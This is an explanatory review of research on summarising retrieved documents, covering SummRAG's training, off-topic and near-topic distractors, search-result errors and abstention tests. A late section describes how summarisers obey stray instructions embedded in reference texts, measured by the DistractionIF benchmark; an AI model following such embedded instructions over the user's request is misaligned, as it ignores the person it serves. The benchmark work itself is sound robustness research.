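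Mistral-7B had difficulty learning what the markers meant, so Liu and colleagues replaced each one with a plain sentence before training. The conflict marker became a statement that the retrieved text is relevant but conflicts with the user's text. Mistral-7B could already process sentences like this, so it needed fewer examples. The sentence also influences the rest of the reply, because each word a model writes depends on the words before it. After writing that the retrieved text should be ignored, the model is likely to summarise only the user's text. However, as in LogicSumm's prompts, the model gives its verdict before writing any comparison of the two texts.

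The training itself uses the standard objective for language models:

maximise the average of log p(y | x)

Here x is the instruction and the retrieved text, y is the response in the dialogue, and p is the probability the model assigns to that response. Liu and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. If W is a table of weights with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA uses W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. If r is 8, B and A together hold about 66,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Liu and colleagues do not report r or the number of training dialogues, so readers cannot tell how much data the method needs.

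### Five documents, one at a time

For a topic with several documents, SummRAG keeps a running summary. At each step the model receives the topic, the running summary, one new document and a count of the documents left. If S is the running summary, D the new document, q the topic and t the number of the step, the rule is:

S_t = S_(t−1) if D_t is off topic

S_t = G(q, S_(t−1), D_t) if D_t is on topic

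Here is how this should work for the topic "the opening of the Harrow Bridge" with five documents, two of them off topic:

| Step | New document | Verdict | Running summary after the step | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cars first crossed the Harrow Bridge in 2019, after three years of building work. | On topic | The Harrow Bridge opened in 2019 after three years of building work. | 4 |
| 2 | The river Wend holds trout and grayling. The fishing season opens in March. | Off topic | The Harrow Bridge opened in 2019 after three years of building work. | 3 |
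| 3 | The mayor cut the ribbon on the Harrow Bridge in front of 400 people. | On topic | The Harrow Bridge opened in 2019 after three years of building work. The mayor cut the ribbon in front of 400 people. | 2 |
| 4 | The Harrow Museum has opened a gallery of bridge paintings. | Off topic | The Harrow Bridge opened in 2019 after three years of building work. The mayor cut the ribbon in front of 400 people. | 1 |
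| 5 | The Wend ferry made its last crossing on the day the Harrow Bridge opened. | On topic | The Harrow Bridge opened in 2019 after three years of building work. The mayor cut the ribbon in front of 400 people, and the Wend ferry stopped running that day. | 0 |

When the count reaches zero, the model returns the running summary as its answer. Liu and colleagues trained the model on dialogues with five documents, but the count can start higher. They also tested it on eight and ten documents.

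The model writes out the running summary again at every step, so the summary stays unchanged in steps 2 and 4 only if the model copies it correctly. A later system for answering questions about very long texts removes this risk. In *When to Memorize and When to Stop*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the model output a yes or no along with its proposed new notes, and if the answer is no, the software discards the proposal and keeps the old notes. They added this rule because an earlier system, MemAgent, rewrote its notes after every chunk of text and could fill them with irrelevant material, leaving less room for later evidence.

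Skipping documents can lower accuracy, because the system never returns to a document it wrongly rejected. Song, Jing and colleagues (2026) report results in *MemDuet* for LycheeMemory, a question-answering system whose skipping rule can be switched off. With the rule on, the system ran far faster on the longest inputs, but its accuracy was 1 to 7 percentage points lower at all nine input lengths. Better selection may avoid this loss. In Song and colleagues' own system, a small model picks out promising chunks and a larger one checks them before changing the notes. This system scored higher than MemAgent at nine of ten lengths, although its training also differed.

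SummRAG's document-by-document method also has no marker for conflicts. Suppose Document B, with its 2021 date, arrived at step 3. It is on topic, so the model should combine it with a running summary that gives 2019. By then Document A is no longer in the prompt, and the running summary doesn't record where 2019 came from. GPT-4 Turbo's instructions for writing these dialogues require keeping all the information in the running summary, so the model might keep both years, but it could not attribute 2019 to a source or check it. Scenario 7 does not test this because its only problem documents are off-topic.

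### The gains in logical accuracy

SummRAG, the trained Mistral-7B, scored 1.00 on both scenarios with a topic and one document, 0.97 on off-topic pairs, 1.00 on agreeing pairs and 0.79 on conflicting pairs. The score on agreeing pairs shows that SummRAG did not raise its conflict score by reporting conflicts everywhere. Its average across agreeing and conflicting pairs is 0.90, compared with 0.36 for Mistral-7B with plain instructions and 0.80 for Claude 2.

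Liu and colleagues conclude that the model already had the necessary understanding and only needed guidance in applying it. The prompt experiments partly support this. With the right prompt, Mistral-7B could do well without this training on any one of the scenarios that depend on relevance. But the trained model did well on all of them, which no single style of prompt achieved.

The lead on conflicts is less certain than it looks. With 43 cases, 0.79 is 34 correct answers and Claude 2's 0.60 is 26. If the two models were equally good, the best estimate of their shared accuracy would be 60 ÷ 86 = 0.698. The standard error of the difference would then be:

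√(0.698 × 0.302 × (1/43 + 1/43)) = 0.099

The observed difference is 0.186, so z = 0.186 ÷ 0.099, or about 1.9. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 6% of the time (p ≈ 0.06), so the difference is not quite significant at the usual 5% level. The difference from untrained Mistral-7B, which got 25 right, is just significant at that level (p ≈ 0.04).

This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent. If both models received the same 43 pairs, a better test would use only the pairs where one model was right and the other wrong. If SummRAG correctly answered the 26 pairs that Claude 2 did and eight more, p would be 0.008. If the models failed on entirely different pairs, 17 for Claude 2 and nine for SummRAG, p would be 0.17. Readers could calculate the actual value if the result for each pair were published.

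On Scenario 7, SummRAG scored 0.86, or about 84 of 98 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.77 to 0.91. Liu and colleagues report no logical accuracy for any other model on this scenario, so it is unclear how much of that score is due to the training. Each case also involves a decision about every document in the set. If the judge required all of these decisions to be right, and errors were independent, a model would need about 98% accuracy on each document to score 0.86 on sets of eight.

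### Adding off-topic documents to a set

Liu and colleagues did compare methods on the quality of summaries of several documents. They started with five relevant documents, then added three off-topic ones to make eight, and five to make ten. The alternatives to SummRAG were three common ways of summarising a set, all using untrained Mistral-7B. LangChain's *Summarization*, a guide to a popular programming library for language models, describes them:

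- "Stuff" puts every document into one prompt and asks for a summary.
- "Map-reduce" summarises each document separately, then asks for a summary of those summaries.
- "Refine" goes through the documents in order, each time giving the model the latest summary and one new document to update it with.

The ROUGE-1 scores against GPT-4 Turbo's reference summaries were as follows:

| Method | 5 documents, none off topic | 8 documents, 3 off topic | 10 documents, 5 off topic |
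|---|---|---|---|
| Stuff | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Map-reduce | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Refine | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| SummRAG | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

SummRAG's score stays level as off-topic documents are added, while the other methods' scores fall. But its advantage over the simplest method, putting every document in one prompt, is small. The two methods do equally well with five documents, and adding three off-topic documents lowers the single-prompt score by only 0.01. With those eight documents, the single prompt has a higher ROUGE-2 than SummRAG, 0.16 against 0.13. SummRAG has a clear lead only with ten documents.

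Map-reduce and refine do worse, probably in large part because of their prompts. All three methods begin with a prompt that names the topic and tells the model to skip irrelevant text. Map-reduce's second prompt omits both the topic and that instruction. If the first stage summarised the fishing document as "The river Wend holds trout and grayling", nothing in the second prompt would tell the model to leave that sentence out.

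The refine method has a bigger problem, because its later prompt, as printed in the paper's appendix, has a place for only one text to summarise and no separate place for the existing summary. If the program filled that place with only the new document, each step would have discarded the previous summary, and the final output would have covered only the last document. This would explain the low score of 0.30 even when every document was relevant. It might also explain the rise from 0.19 to 0.24 when two more off-topic documents were added, because the result would depend heavily on which document came last.

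LangChain's sample prompt for refine includes the existing summary and tells the model to return it unchanged if the new text is not useful, which is almost the same rule that SummRAG teaches through training. Liu and colleagues do not report running Mistral-7B with this prompt but without SummRAG's training, which would have shown how much the rule achieves on its own. They also do not report how the trained model performs with all the documents in one prompt. Because the test changes both the training and the reading method, it can't show which of them made the summaries more resistant to off-topic documents.

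### Off-topic text or just more text?

The sets with more off-topic documents are also longer, so a falling score could mean that the model used irrelevant material or that it handles long prompts badly regardless of their content. SummRAG's score stays level, which fits both explanations because its prompts hold one document at a time.

Tests that separate the two have reached different conclusions. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant filler text between a problem and the question about it. With 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of filler, Llama-3.1-8B could still copy 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also dropped when the filler was blank space, and when the researchers hid the filler from the model but kept the same distance between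 problem and question. They found similar declines in a later version of Mistral-7B.

Yinuo Liu, who did not work on LogicSumm, disputes in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) that length is to blame when the task is to find a fact. Small models had to find a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long prompt. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly at least 96% of the time even with 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence around the fact. When the filler was hidden using Du and colleagues' method, accuracy fell to about 50%, so hiding the filler did more harm than leaving it visible. The most harmful filler by far gave a different code for the same river. Filler in the same format but about other things had little effect in shorter prompts. However, blank space lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so length may still matter when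 a model has to reason about what it finds.

Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, came closer to the control that SummRAG's test needs. They took questions with 20 Wikipedia passages each, two to four of which were needed for the answer, and removed irrelevant passages in stages. They kept the total length the same at each stage by extending the remaining passages with more text from the same articles. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 generally scored 5 to 10% higher with fewer documents, while Qwen2 hardly changed. These irrelevant passages were close to the question's subject. When they used random passages instead, the larger models improved as the number of documents grew.

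All three papers score short answers, while a summary has to draw on far more of the text. Still, their results suggest that the kind of off-topic document matters at least as much as the number. For SummRAG, the simplest control would be to also score summaries of the original set with three more relevant documents added, and with five. A second control would keep the total at ten documents and replace random off-topic ones with near-topic ones, like the museum's gallery of bridge paintings.

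### Training data that resemble the test

Liu and colleagues used the same procedure to make the test cases and the training data. SummRAG had therefore been trained on near-copies with altered numbers and dates, while Claude 2 and the other models were given only the instructions. Some of SummRAG's lead on the conflict test may come from learning that a near-copy usually means a conflict.

The choice of GPT-4 Turbo as judge matters more here than it did for the untrained models, because it also wrote SummRAG's training dialogues and might favour a model trained on its own text. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measures this kind of bias by training student models on text from three large models and having the students compete in pairs. It then checks whether each large model, acting as judge, gives its own student a higher win rate than the other judges do. Nobody appears to have run this check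 on SummRAG.

SummRAG probably picked up some of GPT-4 Turbo's phrasing, which may have raised its ROUGE scores. When summarising a single relevant text, with nothing to reject, it scored 0.48, compared with 0.42 to 0.44 for untrained Mistral-7B. That gain is about as large as SummRAG's lead over the one-prompt method with ten documents. Phrasing alone can't explain why the lead appears only when off-topic documents are present, but it makes the size of the lead hard to interpret.

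Later training sets use harder off-topic documents, including two described in *Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026). In one, all five retrieved documents are irrelevant, and the model learns to end its output at once. In the other, it learns to summarise only what is relevant to the query. One example keeps a passage about the kickboxer Badr Hari and leaves out passages about other fighters, which are much closer to the subject than a random news article would be. Ending the output at once is a crude way to abstain, because a user who receives a blank reply can't tell that the search found nothing relevant.

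*Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) trains a model to condense retrieved documents before a second model uses them to answer a question. A document counts as evidence if it contains the correct answer. This rule is easy to apply to questions, but a summary request has no single correct answer to look for.

Stronger models may gain less from this kind of training. In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions despite irrelevant documents. Across four sets of questions, the best method raised the share of exactly matching answers from 2% to 47% for Llama-2-7B, and from 35% to 49% for the newer Llama-3-8B. For the newer model, training on the top search result worked better than the more elaborate methods. Part of the older model's gain must have come from learning the expected format, because a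 correct answer inside a longer sentence does not count as an exact match. SummRAG's training probably also taught Mistral-7B some of LogicSumm's response format.

### The Amazon example

Liu and colleagues also give an example of how training changed the model's judgement of relevance. A user asks for a summary about the American stock market, and the search returns a text about Amazon's shares. Untrained Mistral-7B summarises the text. The trained model replies that the text concerns forecasts for Amazon's share price and gives no information about the market as a whole. When the user asks instead about the performance of different companies in that market, the trained model summarises the same text.

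For a single document, the trained model's first reply is the more helpful one, because a reader who asked about the market could otherwise mistake Amazon's prospects for the whole market's. This is only one example, and Liu and colleagues do not measure how often the stricter standard leads the model to reject something useful.

The same standard could cause trouble when the model reads documents one at a time. Suppose the search returned five documents, each about the shares of a different large company. None describes the American stock market as a whole, so the model might reject all five and produce an empty summary. Together, they could have supported a reasonable account of how large companies' shares were doing, provided the summary named the five companies it was based on.

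## Open-domain summarisation: what happens when search picks the documents

Liu and colleagues picked SummRAG's off-topic documents at random. In an earlier and much larger study, *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022, revised 2023), Giorgi and colleagues used a search engine instead. They took five collections of documents with human-written summaries, replaced the documents with search results and measured how much worse the models' summaries became. Most of the models were small and trained only to summarise, and general-purpose language models have since replaced them, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The study also simulated each kind of search error separately, which few tests do.

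### Replacing hand-picked documents with search results

Tests of multi-document summarisation usually give the model a set of documents that somebody has already selected. These were the five collections:

| Collection | What the reference summary is | Documents per summary (mean) | Documents in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-News | A news summary from the website Newser | 2.7 | 154,544 |
| WCEP-10 | A short entry from Wikipedia's current events pages | 9.1 | 92,560 |
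| Multi-XScience | The related-work section of a scientific article | 4.1 | 165,546 |
| MS^2 | The main findings of a medical review | 17 | 415,333 |
| Cochrane | The main findings of a medical review | 9 | 51,208 |

The collections contain no queries with which to search for replacement documents, so Giorgi and colleagues used the reference summary as a "pseudo-query", except for MS^2, where the review's background section worked better. For the Harrow Bridge, this would mean searching for "The Harrow Bridge opened in 2019 after three years of building work" instead of "Harrow Bridge". A real user couldn't do this, because they don't have the summary yet. When the researchers had language models such as GPT-3 write queries for a sample of Multi-News, precision and recall fell by at least 8 percentage points.

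The index, meaning the set of documents to search, held every document in the same collection, which is tiny compared with the web. Both choices make the search easier, so Giorgi and colleagues regard the losses they measured as a minimum. They ran each search with BM25, which counts shared words, and with Contriever, which compares embeddings.

They chose k, the number of documents to retrieve, in three ways:

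- The maximum is the largest number of documents that any example in the collection has, which is 10 for Multi-News.
- The mean is the average number, which rounds to 3 for Multi-News.
- The "oracle" is the number of documents in that example's original set, which a real system would not know.

When BM25 retrieved three documents (k = 3) on Multi-News, it had a recall of 0.74 and a precision of 0.64, so on average about two of the three came from the original set. With k set to 10, recall rose to 0.82 and precision fell to 0.22, so about two of the ten came from the original set. The seven extra documents therefore added very little relevant material.

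The summariser received the retrieved documents but not the query. Unlike the models in LogicSumm, it had no stated topic to check the documents against, so it could only judge from the documents themselves which ones belonged together.

### How far the scores fell

The scores below are the average of the ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L F1 scores, multiplied by 100. They come from Multi-News with BM25:

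| Model | Original documents | Change with k = 10 | Change with k = 3 | Change with oracle k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMERA | 31.66 | −7.39 | −2.82 | −1.61 |
| PEGASUS | 31.23 | −8.49 | −2.08 | −1.15 |
| LSG-BART | 30.05 | −6.44 | −1.77 | −0.80 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23.86 | −2.46 | −1.59 | −0.47 |

The first three models had been trained on Multi-News. GPT-3.5 Turbo received only instructions and two example summaries. The instructions discouraged abstention by including "Do not refuse to answer", and they had nothing about leaving out irrelevant articles.

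With ten documents, PRIMERA's ROUGE score fell by 23% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 10%. PRIMERA still scored higher (24.27 against 21.40), but ROUGE may undervalue GPT-3.5 Turbo. Giorgi and colleagues point out that people often prefer summaries by GPT models to those by smaller trained models, even when the GPT summaries have lower ROUGE scores.

When k was 10, truncation was a problem as well as irrelevant documents. The trained models had a fixed input length, and the software cut every document to an equal share of it. PEGASUS could take 1,024 tokens, so it received about 340 tokens of each document when there were three and about 100 when there were ten. Its performance also dropped the most, and some of that drop may come from the missing parts of relevant articles.

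The losses in the other collections were much smaller. With BM25 and the largest k, PRIMERA lost 1.02 of its 35.50 points on WCEP-10 and 0.57 of its 18.31 on Multi-XScience. LED, another trained summariser, lost 0.14 of its 19.66 points on MS^2 and 0.28 of its 17.39 on Cochrane. Yet search did far worse on the scientific and medical collections than on news. On Multi-XScience, about 19 of the 20 retrieved documents were not in the original set.

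### Why a small drop is not robustness

Reliance on the review's background section would explain the MS^2 results more simply than robustness would. The model always received this section along with the retrieved studies, and the search could not alter it. Submitting the background section as the summary scored only 0.2 points less than the trained model. A model that used this section and ignored the studies would therefore score almost as well when the search returned the wrong ones. Similarly, a model that summarised only the user's note about the Harrow Bridge would never repeat the wrong date from Document B, but it would never use Document A either.

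Other simple substitutes also scored well. On Multi-XScience, copying the one document that shared the most words with the reference summary scored 0.8 points lower than PRIMERA. On Cochrane, using the summary of a different review of similar length scored 5.0 points lower than the trained model, compared with 18.3 points lower for the same method on Multi-News. Since a summary of the wrong review loses only 5 points on Cochrane, summaries could contain serious errors even if the score falls by just 0.28.

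Differences between the collections complicate this comparison, so Giorgi and colleagues also tested PRIMERA on Multi-News with and without training on that collection. With k set to 3, the untrained version's score fell by 0.09 points from 23.58, and the trained version's fell by 2.82 from 31.66. The trained version still scored more than 5 points higher, so ranking the two by smallest loss would put the worse summariser first.

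*Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025) reports a similar result for question answering, where the models most robust to irrelevant documents were not necessarily the best when the documents were good. A robustness test should therefore report the score with irrelevant documents as well as the drop from the score with good ones.

### Simulating one error at a time

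Search results can contain several errors at once, so Giorgi and colleagues went back to the original document sets and introduced one kind of error at a time, affecting anywhere from none to all of the documents. They imitated a weak search by adding or removing randomly chosen documents. They imitated a strong one by removing the relevant documents least similar to the reference summary first, and by adding near-topic documents, meaning the irrelevant ones most similar to that summary.

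As a yardstick they used a change of about 0.5 ROUGE points, the average difference between systems in published conference papers.

| Simulated error | Search failure it imitates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adding irrelevant documents | The search finds the relevant documents but returns others too | A large loss; with a strong search, worse than deletion |
| Deleting relevant documents | The search misses some | A large loss from a few random deletions; little loss from removing the least similar ones first, until over 60% are gone |
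| Replacing relevant documents with irrelevant ones | The search returns the right number, but some are wrong | Among the errors to which summarisers were highly sensitive |
| Duplicating documents | The collection contains copies | Little effect, even with more than 80% duplicated |
| Reordering documents | The ranking changes | No significant effect, except on WCEP-10 |

Large losses occurred mostly in models that scored well to begin with, and errors in fewer than 20% of the documents could cause them. On WCEP-10, shuffling the documents lowered PRIMERA's score by 0.86 points and LSG-BART's by 0.98. WCEP-10's documents are partly ordered by relevance, so models trained on it may have learned to rely on the first few.

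As a control, the researchers translated documents into Danish and back, which changed some of the wording but little of the meaning. The translation had little effect compared with the other changes.

Comparing duplication with addition also helps to separate the effect of irrelevant text from the effect of longer input, which SummRAG's test with five, eight and ten documents could not do. Both duplication and addition lengthen the input and leave less room for each document, but only addition did much harm, so length can't explain most of the harm in these simulations. Length could still matter when the search retrieves ten documents (k = 10), because that more than triples the number of documents in a typical Multi-News example, while duplicating every document only doubles it.

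Giorgi and colleagues note a caveat to the result for duplicates. The simulation added each copy to the set without removing any other document, but in a search with a fixed k, a copy takes a place that another relevant document could have had.

### Precision or coverage

Giorgi and colleagues recommend tuning search for precision, because added documents did more harm than missing ones. *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* (2026) similarly describes search for language models as a "noise gate" whose main purpose is no longer to maximise recall.

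But deletion was harmless only when the researchers used the reference summary to choose which documents to remove. Random deletion quickly lowered the scores. A system that keeps only the top few results has no reference summary, so whether a strict cut-off is harmless depends on how well it ranks the documents.

A newer test measured how much information goes missing. Ju, Verberne and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG*, took 100 examples from Multi-News and had Llama-3.1-70B turn each human-written summary into an open-ended query and a set of detailed questions. A smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, then wrote a report from retrieved passages. The report's coverage was the percentage of the questions that it answered, according to an LLM judge:

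| What the model received | Coverage |
|---|---|
| The query alone | 21.4 |
| Passages found by BM25 | 38.2 |
| BM25 passages after the best-performing reranker | 46.4 |
| Ideal passages, which together answer every question | 61.8 |

The BM25 passages contained answers to only 39.3% of the questions, so missing information probably explains much of the gap between 38.2 and 61.8. Even with ideal passages, the model left out more than a third of what it could have reported.

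Coverage alone does not penalise a report for including irrelevant material. Ju and colleagues also measure density, which compares a report's coverage per token with that of the ideal passages, so padding lowers the score. Neither measure would distinguish harmless padding from a claim about the wrong person. The test also doesn't vary irrelevant and missing passages separately, so it can't show how strict a search should be.

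Their queries are more realistic than whole reference summaries used as queries, although a language model wrote them with access to the summary. Giorgi and colleagues had called for collections with proper queries. The two ODSum collections, which *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025) uses to compare retrieval systems, include queries and human-written summaries.

### Training on imperfect search results

Giorgi and colleagues also trained the summarisers for three more passes through the training data, using search results from Contriever with the mean k. This improved summaries of retrieved documents on Multi-News and Multi-XScience. But it could worsen summaries of the original documents on Multi-News, WCEP-10 and Cochrane, and results on the last two were sometimes unstable. Perhaps training on irrelevant documents also leads a model to make less use of relevant ones.

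*Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* tried a related method for question answering, replacing the lowest-ranked search results with random documents during training. Combined with training answers taken from another model, this gave the best balance between robustness and overall performance. However, random documents are easy to recognise, so a model trained on them may not learn to reject near-topic ones.

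### The errors that readers noticed

To check the ROUGE results, three of the study's authors compared pairs of PRIMERA summaries for 50 Multi-News examples. PRIMERA wrote one summary in each pair from the original documents and the other from BM25 results with k set to 3. The judges had not worked with the models' outputs before, and the summaries appeared in random order.

In 150 judgements of coverage, the judges preferred the summary of the original documents 60 times, the summary based on search results 23 times, and neither 67 times. For informativeness, the counts were 69, 27 and 54. Giorgi and colleagues report both differences as highly significant, but their test appears to treat three judgements of the same pair as independent, which overstates the evidence. The preference is still clear, although using search results lowered the ROUGE score by only 2.82 points.

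They describe four of the failures:

- The original articles were about a fundraising campaign for the actress Dawn Wells. The search added one about a campaign for a musician whose wife had died in childbirth. The summary covered only the musician, and described him as having given birth.
- A British woman had fallen from a cruise ship. The search added an article about another woman, who had jumped from one. According to the summary, the cruise line said that the British woman had jumped.
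- Theresa May and Andrea Leadsom were the last two candidates for British prime minister. The search added an article reporting Leadsom's withdrawal. The summary said that May would take over in two days, and also that the winner would be announced in September.
- Two articles written after the 2016 Oscars described efforts to make the film academy more diverse. The search missed one of them and added two from before the ceremony that criticised the lack of black nominees. The summary suggested that little had changed.

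All the added articles were related to the story. The musician and the second cruise passenger are near-topic cases, in which the model either replaced the story with facts about one person or attributed those facts to someone else.

In the other two cases, the added articles were about the right subject but from a different time. The report of Leadsom's withdrawal may have been the most useful article in the set. A good summary would have said that the earlier articles expected a contest and that Leadsom then withdrew. PRIMERA's summary included both versions and did not mention the conflict. The withdrawal article counts as irrelevant in the study because it was not in the original set, so a summary that correctly used it could still have lost ROUGE points.

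### Which irrelevant documents do harm?

The simulations added both random and near-topic documents, but Giorgi and colleagues do not discuss which did more harm. Later comparisons come mainly from question answering. Amiraz and colleagues cite earlier findings that random passages do not harm answers but distracting ones do. Better search can return more distracting passages, which could explain an odd result on Cochrane. With the largest k, Contriever found more of the relevant studies than BM25 (recall of 0.64 against 0.57), but its results lowered the summary score by 0.94 points, compared with 0.28 for BM25.

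One well-known paper, *The Power of Noise* (2024), went further and reported that random documents can improve answers. Cuconasu and colleagues gave small models a question, the passage containing the answer and a varying number of other passages. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The Powerless Noise* (2026) and found the same effect with the original settings. Llama 2 answered 56.5% of questions correctly from the right passage alone and 58.7% when 14 random passages came before it. One near-topic passage in the same position lowered accuracy to 42.8%.

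Mazuryk and colleagues then looked at what the models had written. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer, and output was cut off after 15 tokens. Many of the answers marked wrong were incomplete, or were refusals even though the answer was present. Llama 3 often wrote a row of underscores. These failures were less common when the prompt contained more documents, so adding random passages appeared to help.

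The researchers then used each model's normal chat format, removed the five-token limit and the "NO-RES" option, and allowed 100 tokens of output. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after these changes:

| Model | Original settings, right passage alone | Original settings, 14 random passages added | New settings, right passage alone | New settings, 14 random passages added |
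|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon3 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

Random passages no longer helped and instead led to a small loss. With a second reworded prompt, Qwen2.5 still gained about 2 percentage points from random passages, but the other models did not.

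The new settings were only tried with random passages. The sharp fall caused by one near-topic passage was measured with the original settings, which had distorted the results for random passages, so the true fall may be smaller.

A test with more recent commercial models found a much smaller difference. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, asked 270 questions about long documents such as reports and manuals. They added two or four other documents, either near-topic or random, and kept the two kinds similar in length. GPT-5 mini answered 76.3% of questions correctly with no added documents, 74.8% with four random ones and 70.7% with four near-topic ones. Grok 4.3 scored 74.4%, 70.7% and 68.2%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 73.3%, 71.1% and 72.6%, so it did slightly better with near-topic documents than with random ones.

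When Luo and colleagues combined the results for two and four documents, the difference between near-topic and random documents was statistically significant only for GPT-5 mini. The near-topic sets were also slightly longer, which may explain part of the difference.

Random text is not always harmless either. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied how small open models complete sentences such as "The capital of Germany is". In one example, putting "Computers are useful" first lowered the model's raw score for "Berlin" by 1.1. A longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3, almost as much as the 2.6 drop from a false statement that the capital was Munich. A statement that Paris is the capital of France raised the score by 1.8, probably because it showed the model what kind of answer to give. A lower raw score does not always change the answer, but irrelevant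 text also reduced accuracy on four other tasks.

In each model, Kukreja and colleagues traced part of this interference to about ten attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Blocking those heads' access to the irrelevant text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy and largely preserved the benefit of useful text.

The condensing step in *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* is closer to summarising. In tests with Flan-T5-large, adding irrelevant or factually wrong documents lowered answer accuracy by 5.68 to 15.92%. Irrelevant documents had only a minor effect on more capable models. The tests scored only the final answers, so a condensed text could include irrelevant material without lowering the score.

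These results may understate the danger of near-topic documents in a summary. A question such as "How much has the campaign for Dawn Wells raised?" lets the model rule out an article about the musician's campaign, but a request to summarise the articles gives it no such clue. A summary also states several facts where a short answer states one, so it can answer the main question correctly and still attribute somebody else's actions to the cruise passenger.

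### Text that reads like an instruction

A relevant document can also mislead a summariser if it contains an instruction meant for someone else. Suppose Document A came from an editor's draft and ended with "cut to one line and put the dates in a table". The editor wrote the note for a colleague, but a model might follow it even though the user asked for a paragraph.

*The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a benchmark that tests whether models ignore stray instructions in a reference text. Each case has one real instruction and a text containing three stray ones, such as an editing note or a leftover request for a particular format. The tasks include translating, extracting information and condensing text, but not summarising retrieved documents. A model passes only if it completes the task in the right format and ignores all three stray instructions.

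In the Qwen3 family of open models, larger models did worse. Without a reasoning step, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) passed 66.0% of cases, and the largest (235 billion) passed 37.6%. Reasoning before answering lowered the scores of the standard models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, but raised the scores of three models, including the largest, that use only part of their network for each token. Leading commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro generally did better, but none passed every case.

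Su and colleagues looked for an explanation in perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. For each model, they calculated:

robustness margin = perplexity of a distracted answer ÷ perplexity of a correct answer

A higher ratio means the model assigns the distracted answer a lower probability relative to the correct one. The ratio was 2.24 for the smallest model and 1.30 for the 32-billion-parameter model, so the larger model distinguished less sharply between the two answers. However, the distracted answers all came from the largest Qwen3 model, and the correct ones from Gemini 3 Pro. Larger Qwen3 models may write more like the largest one, which would lower the ratio even if they were no more likely to follow stray instructions.

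Su and colleagues reduced the problem by training the 8-billion-parameter model on 2,000 practice cases and rewarding it for each criterion it met. Its pass rate rose from 54.0% to 66.0% when the instruction and the text were in one message, and from 60.0% to 75.5% when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers usually put it. When the text came first and the instruction followed in a later message, the pass rate rose by only 2.9 percentage points. The model's scores on two general tests of following instructions also rose slightly, so learning to ignore stray instructions had not made it ignore the user's.

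## Asking for a summary of a topic the documents do not cover

Suppose a user asks for a summary of what the Harrow Bridge cost, and the search returns ten articles about its opening, none of which mentions money. The model should abstain. The missing information is harder to notice here than in LogicSumm's off-topic cases, which use random news articles, because every article is about the right bridge and together they contain plenty of material for a plausible summary.

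In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) tested whether models abstain when asked to summarise a topic the documents do not cover. They reused the SummHay collection because they needed documents with known contents to be sure that a topic was absent.

### Documents built around known facts

Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Summary of a Haystack*, made SummHay by choosing facts first and then having language models write documents that contain them. In one scenario, three students prepare for an exam. A model lists subtopics, such as managing stress, and writes several "insights" for each, which are specific statements that usually include a number, date or name. For example, a student suggests a five-minute break after every 25 minutes of study. For each document, the software picks insights at random and a model writes about 750 words that include them all.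 A set of 100 such documents is a "haystack". SummHay has five haystacks of news articles and five of conversations, and each haystack has about 62 insights.

Since the builders know which documents contain which insights, they can score a summary without a reference summary. An LLM judge gives each expected insight 100 points if the summary covers it fully, 50 if partly and 0 if not at all. The coverage score is the average of these points. GPT-4o's judgements correlated at 0.72 with those of human annotators, whose judgements correlated at 0.77 with one another.

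Coverage penalises missing content but not unsupported content. Belem and colleagues therefore ran the comparison in both directions, which gave them two scores:

recall = expected insights covered ÷ all expected insights

hallucination rate = summary points that match no expected insight ÷ all summary points

Suppose the documents contain five insights about stress. A model writes six bullet points, and four of them each match a different insight. Its recall is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 and its hallucination rate is 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33.

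The tests used groups of two to ten documents and five older models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B. Partly covered insights counted as correct, which made little difference for news but changed the scores for conversations by up to about 30 percentage points.

### The absent-topic test

In 250 cases, Belem and colleagues changed the request to name a subtopic that fit the scenario but was not discussed in the documents. In the student scenario, for example, they might ask the model about managing stress when the conversations cover only note-taking and timetables. The prompt twice instructed the model to write "No insights found" if it found nothing on the subtopic.

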